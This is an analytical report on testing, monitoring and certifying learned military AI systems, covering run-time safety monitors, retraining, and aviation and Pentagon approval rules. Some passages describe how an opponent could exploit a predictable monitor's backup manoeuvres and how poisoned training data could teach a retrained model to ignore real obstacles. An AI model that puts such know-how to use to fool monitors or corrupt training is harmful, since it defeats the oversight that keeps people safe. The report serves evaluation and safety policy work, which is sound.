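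The pilots tested the monitor, Guardrails, adversarially by trying to break its limits. These were a load of 0.2 to 4 g, an altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet and an invisible boundary on the ground track. In 14 tests over five flights, the aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and did not cross the boundary. It exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because it overshot the commands that Guardrails had capped. When a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down slightly.

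Fourteen successes in 14 tests would by themselves be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. A mathematical proof provides stronger evidence, but it applies to a simplified aircraft, treated as a single point with no wind and an idealised response to commands. The small overshoots came from the difference between that model and the real jet. Singletary and colleagues cite theory and experience with drones and walking robots to argue that such simple models suffice in practice. A designer can also set the limits slightly inside the real ones.

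In these flights, Guardrails supervised people rather than learned agents. An agent trained to defeat it might find sequences of commands that no pilot would try, and nobody has published such a test on the aircraft. Extending Guardrails to avoid other aircraft is left to future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related method that kept aircraft flown by a neural network from colliding or crossing boundaries, but only in simulations, including one of the X-62A.

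### What a monitor cannot judge

Run-time assurance can guarantee limits on altitude, load and position because the aircraft measures these quantities and can control them. Separation from another aircraft is harder to guarantee because it also depends on what that aircraft does. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for planned formation flights, requires safety only for "reasonable" speeds, turns and altitudes of the lead aircraft. An enemy has no reason to fly that way. If he turns more sharply than the monitor's designers assumed, or falsifies his position, the guarantee no longer holds.

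Such a guarantee does not ensure good tactics. An agent can fly straight and level while an enemy gets behind it without breaking any limit. Altitude and speed limits also cannot establish that a target is hostile. To check identification, the monitor would need its own recogniser, which would itself need evidence that it was reliable. Designers can make the monitor block weapon use outside a permitted area or without a person's approval. This limits the harm a mistaken identification can cause but does not prevent the mistake.

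A monitor may also help an enemy, because its backup manoeuvres are simple enough to predict. An opponent who copied Banger's tactic and drew an agent down to its minimum altitude would know that a pull-up was coming and could wait for it. Testers therefore need to run mock combat with the monitor switched on, since it may cause an agent to lose fights it would otherwise win.

### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

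If an agent completes 3,000 independent, random trials without failing, its failure rate is below roughly 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies to the version tested, in conditions like those of the trials, and does not carry over to a retrained version, which has completed no trials.

The old result still helps if the two versions behave almost identically. The new version can fail only where the old one would have failed or where the two behave differently, so

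new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of missions on which they differ

If the two versions flew identically in another 3,000 simulated missions, the share of missions on which they differ would also be below 0.1 per cent. The new version's failure rate would then be below 0.2 per cent. Because both estimates have to hold, the confidence in that figure would be at least 90 per cent.

But developers retrain an agent to change its behaviour, and even rare differences between the old and new versions can affect most missions. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute mission contains 6,000 decisions. If the versions disagree on one decision in 1,000, more than 99 per cent of missions will include at least one disagreement. After a disagreement, the new version may enter situations that the old one never met, and the formula then gives no useful bound.

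An update can also improve the behaviour developers are watching while damaging something else. Suppose retraining removes a failure that happened once in 1,000 missions but adds a different one that happens once in 500. Repeating the old failure case will show a clear improvement, while 300 new random trials will have a 55 per cent chance of missing the new failure. Gleave and colleagues saw this kind of regression when a runner they had retrained against an adversary could no longer beat a normal opponent. Repeating the same retraining procedure can also produce unequal models, as it did in three retrainings of the network defender KEEP.

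Resistance to attack is especially easy to lose in retraining, because training on ordinary new data does not keep the worst-case error low. Unless developers include newly generated attacks every time they retrain, they may deliver a version that flies better in routine tests but no longer resists attack.

### Frozen, retrained or still learning

Freezing a model keeps it identical to the version that testers approved, but the conditions it faces can still change. An enemy can study the model and change tactics, as Banger did against Falco, which could not adapt. The 0.1 per cent bound may then no longer apply, even though the aircraft is the same.

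Engineers can retrain a model frequently on the ground and test each frozen version before release, as they did in the X-62A campaign. Uploading software in flight is the same in principle if engineers trained and checked the new version on the ground, because the aircraft itself does not learn during the flight.

DARPA can now retrain the models in its RACER vehicles for a new environment in a day rather than weeks, programme manager Stuart Young says in *RACER's finish line* (2026). The models need to adapt to unfamiliar country because they predict terrain that the vehicles' sensors cannot fully detect. Soldiers used the vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a large exercise in November 2025. DARPA gives no figures for how well the retrained models drive or how long it takes to test one.

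Testing could easily take longer than training. If ten vehicles each completed 20 independent runs a day, 3,000 runs would take 15 days. A team that retrained daily would replace the model 15 times before it finished testing the first version.

Checking the data is slow too. A vehicle that records ten pictures a second for five hours collects 180,000 of them, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 500 hours. Most pictures would therefore go into training without anyone checking them, and an enemy can influence what they show. For example, if developers label ground as passable whenever a vehicle has crossed it safely, an enemy could leave out harmless objects that look like real obstacles, so that the next model learns to ignore the real ones. With a one-day retraining cycle, the whole fleet would have that model by the following morning.

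If a model learns in service, its weights change during or between missions without a new release. Three thousand missions are then not all trials of the same model, so the 0.1 per cent bound doesn't apply to any particular model. Twenty vehicles that start out identical may be running twenty different models by evening, and accident investigators would need a record of the exact weights at the time. Young describes "learning the new environment" as part of RACER's adaptation, but he doesn't specify whether any weights change while a vehicle is driving.

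Developers can restrict such learning, for example by letting only a few parameters change, keeping each within a tested range and restoring the approved version after every mission. Testers could then examine the extremes of that range in advance. Without restrictions like these, the safety case depends almost entirely on the run-time monitor.

### Evidence worth keeping

Aviation and Pentagon rules determine how much testing an update requires, but the technical case for reusing earlier test evidence depends on what the update left unchanged.

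| Evidence from earlier versions | Value after retraining | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and tests of the monitor and backup | High | Same aircraft, sensors and limits |
| Measurements of how the aircraft flies | High | Same equipment and loads |
| Comparisons of the simulator with real flights | Moderate | New version flies similar manoeuvres |
| Past failures and attacks | Useful as test cases; old passes do not count | Testers also search for new ones |
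| Failure-free missions | Low | Both versions behave nearly alike |
| Record of earlier updates | Moderate | Same training procedure, no enemy interference |

The record of the X-62A's safety trips is the best example of evidence that carries over to a new agent, since the trips had worked for two decades before any learned agent was installed. But a new agent can change how often a monitor has to act. Suppose a monitor fails once in 1,000 interventions. If an agent needs one intervention per 100 flights, the monitor will fail about once in 100,000 flights. If a new version needs one on every flight, it will fail about once in 1,000 flights, even though the monitor is unchanged. Test crews should therefore count interventions from a version's first flight and treat a sharp rise as a reason to stop.

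Although each update produces a new model, the record of earlier updates is evidence about the training procedure. If 60 updates in a row caused no serious regression, the chance that the next one will is below about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A team that retrained daily could build such a record in two months, but only if it tested every version well enough to notice a regression.

Simulated tests are easy to repeat, so developers can run the full set on every version, including a new search for likely failures, like the one Lee and colleagues ran on ACAS X. Test flights are scarcer, and the most useful are those in situations where the old and new versions behave differently in simulation. Developers can start with the least dangerous of these, much as the X-62A's agents flew defensive manoeuvres before flying head-on at another jet.

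## Approving systems that change after testing: aviation and Pentagon rules

How much testing an update needs depends on rules as well as engineering. Civil aviation authorities have so far handled learned models mainly by requiring that they stop learning before installation. The Pentagon expects its weapons to change and requires retesting when they do, but in 2025 it cut the staff of the office that oversees these tests by about half.

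### What aviation software has to show

Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate this by flying, because 95 per cent confidence would require three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft about 340 years of flying day and night. Regulators therefore examine how developers wrote and checked the software.

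The accepted method is DO-178C, a standard that RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, and software that cannot affect safety has to meet none. Developers write requirements, refine them until they are detailed enough to program from, and only then write the code. Every line has to trace back to a requirement, and every requirement needs a test. The team also measures which parts of the code the tests have run, because any code they miss either needs a test or meets no requirement.

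For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program warns the pilot when the aircraft is low and either is descending fast or has its wheels up. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show this for all three.

| Low | Descending fast | Wheels up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
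| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

For each condition, the table has a pair of rows in which only that condition changes, and the warning changes with it.

This method hardly works for a neural network. The network's program is a short loop that multiplies and adds, and a single picture can run every line of it, so the team might reach full coverage after one test. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can write a requirement that explains why one of them is 0.013 instead of 0.014. DO-178C can still show that the loop does its arithmetic correctly, but this doesn't establish whether the advice is good.

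Updates cause trouble for the same reason. When an engineer corrects a line in an ordinary program, the team lists the parts that depend on it and checks those again. Retraining affects the whole model, so the team has to check all of it again.

### Models that have learned and models that are still learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. A frozen model can go through assurance before use, and so can each later version. A model that is still learning would need some form of assurance during operation, and nobody yet knows how to provide that to aviation's standard. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses and gain experience from them. The roadmap is a plan of work and places no requirements on manufacturers.

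The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail. Its guidance of March 2024 adds what it calls learning assurance to the usual software process:

1. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will work, such as the range of weather, heights and runway types.
2. The team collects data and checks that they cover those conditions.
3. It trains the model and tests it on data held back from training.
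4. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and tests the converted version again, since compression and rounding can change its answers.
5. It checks the complete system against the original requirements.

This replaces the missing link between requirements and code with one between requirements and data. A reviewer can ask why the training set has no pictures of wet runways at dusk, even though they can't ask why a weight has its value. This link is weaker because the data can cover every listed condition and the model can still make errors on inputs that fall between the training examples, which is where adversarial examples are found.

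SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for components built with machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its first edition is to cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. That excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the air-combat agents and network defenders described in earlier sections.

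| Document | Latest confirmed step | Frozen models | Models that learn in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | First version, 2024 | Assurance of each version before use | Left for later work |
| EASA guidance and proposed rules | Formal proposal in November 2025, open for comment until February 2026 | Covered where AI assists people or works with them | Not covered |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; final publication unconfirmed in late 2026 | Covered for learning from labelled examples | Not covered |

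Civil aviation can freeze its models because runways are not disguised to fool them and an airline can wait a year for a better version. Regulators also treat deliberate interference mainly as a matter of security, with its own standards, so the conditions a developer must define cover weather and traffic much better than they cover an opponent. Armed forces certify their own aircraft and need not follow civil rules, though they often borrow from them. If they also freeze their models, an enemy may have months to study each version.

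### Approving a plan for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The maker submits the device with a plan that describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

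Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from those scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and does no worse than the old version on any age group. The company could not release a version that failed. If it also wanted the software to find tumours, it would need a new application, because that goes beyond the authorised use.

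The regulator thus approves the test once and lets the maker reuse it for each update. This would suit some military updates, such as retraining a recogniser on pictures of the same vehicles in a new region. But an enemy, unlike a stroke, changes its appearance to defeat the software, and the next countermeasure is unknown when the plan is written. A military plan would have to require both a fixed test and a new search for attacks on every version, with a stated minimum of effort. Otherwise each update could pass the fixed test while becoming easier to fool.

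### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls for enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes its methods after seeing the weapon at work, so a trial against a fixed script would not meet this standard. The directive does not define "sufficient" beyond linking the testing effort to the harm that a mistaken attack could cause.

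The standard applies only to armed systems. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or autonomous cyber capabilities, so CASTLE's network defenders, an unarmed RACER vehicle and the surveillance software in RAND's scenario all fall outside it. Other test rules may still apply to them.

The clause on retesting does not mention machine learning, but its wording is broad enough to include retraining. After the initial operational tests, "any further changes" must go through whatever testing the director of operational testing considers appropriate, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". That purpose covers only safety features, and a retrained recogniser could keep all of them but lose its resistance to painted patterns. A separate clause partly fills this gap by requiring the weapon's owner to watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more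 testing, so that the weapon continues to avoid unintended attacks and resist interference.

The retesting clause also describes software in terms that suit learned models poorly. It requires testers to look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the system moves between states. A drone might have states for searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining its recogniser could change which vehicles cause it to move from tracking to attacking without changing the states or the permitted moves between them. A tester who compared only the two versions' state diagrams would miss this change.

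Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before full development and again before use. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive gives no threshold for a substantial difference, and one would be hard to set for a retrained network. Retraining might change every weight in the network but barely alter the weapon's behaviour, while a small amount of poisoned data could make that behaviour much worse in one situation.

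Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against incoming fire don't need the senior review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons. Neither exception removes the duty to test, which is in a different part of the directive.

The Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed on new data. Before approving a weapon for use, senior officials must see evidence that developers could correct unwanted behaviour in time. The department's directive does not set a similar time requirement for retesting, so a programme could comply with a model that takes a day to retrain and three months to check.

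### The revision that was due in September

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the directive could keep up with the planned growth of one autonomous-warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", as The Cipher Brief reports. He cited the threat, lessons from the war with Iran, and new uses such as hunting mines and intercepting missiles in the first 90 seconds of flight. He argued that such weapons carry different levels of risk and that policy would have to change more often than it had.

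The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its January 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest known.

The revision could change which systems have to face adversarial tests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update of the existing definitions. The choice matters for testing because targeting software can contribute to a mistaken strike without being part of any missile or drone. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according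 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The June memorandum also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without official knowledge and approval. That would stop a supplier from silently replacing a tested model. The government would still have to decide which modifications are material, and test them.

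Standard testing methods were due for internal review in early October. The White House also wants a test range for AI in national security, if money is available.

### The manual for operational testers

The directive gives little guidance on how to test a learned model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 2024, is more practical. Its main limit is that it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. This leaves out agents like those that flew the X-62A and the large language models that the Pentagon now wants to adopt quickly. Like the joint aviation standard, the manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples.

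For those models, the manual asks for several things that earlier sections showed to be necessary:

- Testers keep an independent set of data that developers never see. It includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs, and it grows over time.
- Contracts give testers access to the training data and the model's weights, which makes white-box attacks possible.
- Test plans state how often the model is retrained, whether this happens during the tests, and how each version relates to earlier results.
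- The programme's manager decides in advance which events after fielding will trigger new tests.
- Test organisations support monitoring in service, including automatic alerts and a way to go back to an earlier version.

The manual classes attacks on the model as live fire testing, a term that traditionally means shooting at a vehicle to see whether it and its crew survive. These tests must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. But the glossary loosely defines interrogation as questioning a system to get information and extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, both of which are ordinary uses. A contractor who followed those definitions literally could meet those two requirements without trying to steal or copy the model.

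The Department of Defense set no required score, number of attacks or level of effort in the manual. This flexibility is sensible because a camera differs greatly from a missile seeker. It also means that a programme can comply whether it spends a day or six months attacking its model.

Monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives, has limits too. The National Academies committee listed dirt on a sensor and an update to the sensor's software as possible causes of drift, and called detecting such shifts a major challenge. A single attack may cause no drift, because the camera's other images do not change.

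Britain relies more on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Defence Standard 00-056, its general safety standard for military equipment, requires a safety case. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added Joint Service Publication 936, which requires teams to manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life and makes named senior people responsible. Safety cases work fairly well for systems that are updated, because the owner has to check which steps of the argument still hold for the new version. But if the argument depends on the recogniser being hard to fool, somebody still has to test the new recogniser by attacking it.

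### Fewer testers and more models

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Developers still have to test those programmes, but the office no longer reviews their test plans.

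The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 increased the work of approving systems by requiring the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracts and hiring. The board cannot waive operational testing of a major weapons programme before full production, because US law requires it. But cheap drones and software updates often fall outside the law's definition of a major programme, so the requirement to test them may come only from policy, which the board can waive.

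In May 2026 the number of suppliers whose advanced models could run on the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. If each supplier released a new version every three months, testers would receive 32 versions a year, or one every 11 days. To examine each version for a month, they would have to run about three examinations at a time.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI office, which has taken on much of this work in practice, is short of staff after a round of voluntary departures, according to War on the Rocks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also found a staff shortage there in a review published on 14 October 2026. The office had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports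 these figures, along with the GAO's survey of officials on ten AI projects.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. A team that tests well should find risks, so this alone is not alarming. The other four may have had safer systems, projects at an earlier stage or less thorough tests. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which have the force of a memo, not a formal instruction.

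Most worryingly, three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Every rule described above assumes that someone will notice when a fielded system needs more testing, so without monitoring the duty to retest may never take effect. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations on staffing and on defining the office's duties, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

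### The case for speed

The enemy keeps changing while a system is being tested. Suppose a drone's recogniser finds 80 per cent of its targets when training ends, and enemy camouflage lowers that figure by five percentage points a week. The recogniser would find 70 per cent if it reached the front after two weeks of tests, but only 20 per cent after twelve. The shorter tests might miss a fault that makes the drone useless, but the version tested for two weeks would still find more targets on average unless the chance of such a fault exceeded about 71 per cent. Troops waiting for the better-tested version also remain at risk, because they have to fight with the old one in the meantime.

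Hegseth made this argument on 30 September, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article also gives an estimate that drones have caused about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This figure shows how much a force could lose by lacking good drones, but not how much of any delay comes from testing.

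A revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, goes further and states that the speed of future war and enemies' progress may require completely autonomous systems, according to the text quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told reporters that a person remains involved in every critical decision.

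The argument for speed is strongest for weapons that shoot down drones, because an attacking drone gets through whether the weapon fails to fire or has not yet arrived. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the task force in charge of these defences said it would not tolerate slow procedures while the threat changes quickly. Directive 3000.09 already allows for this to some extent by exempting many supervised defensive weapons from the senior review.

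### The case for finding the failures first

The calculation above counts only targets found, but a hidden fault can also make a weapon attack the wrong thing. Suppose the hurried drone strikes a wrong vehicle on 3 missions in 100 and the well-tested one on 1 in 100. Over 1,000 missions, the hurried drone would find 500 more targets but make 20 more wrong strikes, some of them perhaps on ambulances or the force's own lorries. No formula can settle how many extra targets would justify hitting one ambulance, and a commander who has never measured the hurried drone's error rate does not know that he is making this trade-off.

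Rushing a model into service is riskier when many drones use it, because they all share its weaknesses, whereas poorly trained soldiers each make their own mistakes. An enemy who finds a weakness can use it against every drone with that model until an update arrives. The force that rushed may then lose its whole advantage in a day.

Rushing systems into the field can also slow their adoption. War on the Rocks argues that operators stop using systems they don't trust, and that they cannot sensibly trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped. The best public figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but no available independent measurement shows whether it has. The 2024 figures also measure accuracy,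 not how well the software withstands an opponent's attempts to deceive it.

Both sides would benefit from knowing how long each step takes. Getting permission to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and a security clearance for a new engineer takes most of a year. If an update needs 15 months for permission and 3 for testing, abolishing the tests would save 3 months, while halving the time for permission would save 7.5 and leave the tests intact. This is one reason the critics in War on the Rocks welcome much of the Barrier Removal Board's work but oppose shorter evaluations. It also weakens the case for cutting testers to save time, because a smaller test office is likely to take longer over each system or examine fewer of them.

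The argument for speed seems convincing for a weapon whose worst failure is doing nothing, but it is much weaker for one that chooses among vehicles or people on the ground. A single deadline, such as 30 days, cannot suit both.

### What continuous testing would need

Many people propose continuous testing as a compromise. Automated tests run on each version as soon as it leaves training, a few units use it first, and information from the field feeds into the next round of tests. The Pentagon's manual already calls for testing that keeps pace with development and continues in service. In principle, this lets a force update its systems often without fielding untested versions.

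Frequent updates require better tests, though. If one update in ten has a serious flaw, and the tests miss one flawed update in twenty, then one update in 200 reaches the troops with a serious flaw. A team that releases an update every week has a 23 per cent chance of fielding at least one flawed update in a year (1 − 0.995⁵²). With daily releases, the chance is 84 per cent. To release daily at the same yearly risk as weekly releases, the team would need tests that miss about one-seventh as many of the flawed updates.

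A staged release catches some of the flaws that tests miss. If a new version goes first to ten drones that each fly three missions a day for a week, a flaw that occurs once in 100 missions has an 88 per cent chance of appearing before the rest of the fleet gets the update. This works for accidental failures, but an enemy who has found a weakness can wait to exploit it until every drone has the new version.

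Automatic tests become less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers learn whether a version passed, they learn a little about the hidden test data, and after fifty rounds they may have unintentionally fitted the model to it. Testers need a steady supply of new data and, for adversarial tests, new attacks on each version. Producing these can take far more resources than the update, as it did in the KataGo experiments. A programme that budgets only for retraining will end up reusing old attacks.

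Field reports are also incomplete, because they leave out the hidden vehicles that a drone fails to detect. To find these misses, someone has to check a sample of the pictures in which the drone found nothing, or place some of the force's own vehicles in its path, disguised, and count how many it misses. This takes people and flying hours away from operations. The GAO lists early testing and continuous evaluation among the main difficulties that federal agencies, including the Pentagon, have reported in buying AI.

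Records have to be good enough to connect a failure to a version. New Pentagon software rules, in force since 8 September, require software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and a person must approve AI-made changes to functions that affect safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules cover the use of AI to write and test software, but a recogniser retrained on last week's pictures may contain no new code and would need a similar record of its own.

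Someone must also be able to stop a release. If the team that has promised a weekly update also judges the tests, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. War on the Rocks criticises the Pentagon for relying on measurements by suppliers, who face an even greater temptation. An independent tester with the power to block an update would need enough staff and computing to give a decision within days, or commanders would soon find ways to avoid the tests. When a release fails, the usual remedy is to go back to an earlier version, but this is safe only if the enemy has not already learned to beat that version.

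An FDA-style plan for changes could give such a tester clear rules. The senior officials who approve a weapon could state in advance that retraining on new pictures of the same targets may go ahead after a set of automatic tests and, say, a week of attacks by an independent team. The officials would review the weapon again if it were given new kinds of target or if its safety monitor began to intervene much more often. The plan would also define "substantially differ" for each weapon. The team could spend less time attacking a weapon that defends a base against drones than one that hunts vehicles near a town.

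The Pentagon could build this into its new command from the start. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that, under the founding order, the office planning the command will try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The command is to begin work by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the main dates set for the coming weeks, which concern guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, legal powers and the choice of a commander. None of the dates it lists concerns who will test the command's weapons after each update.
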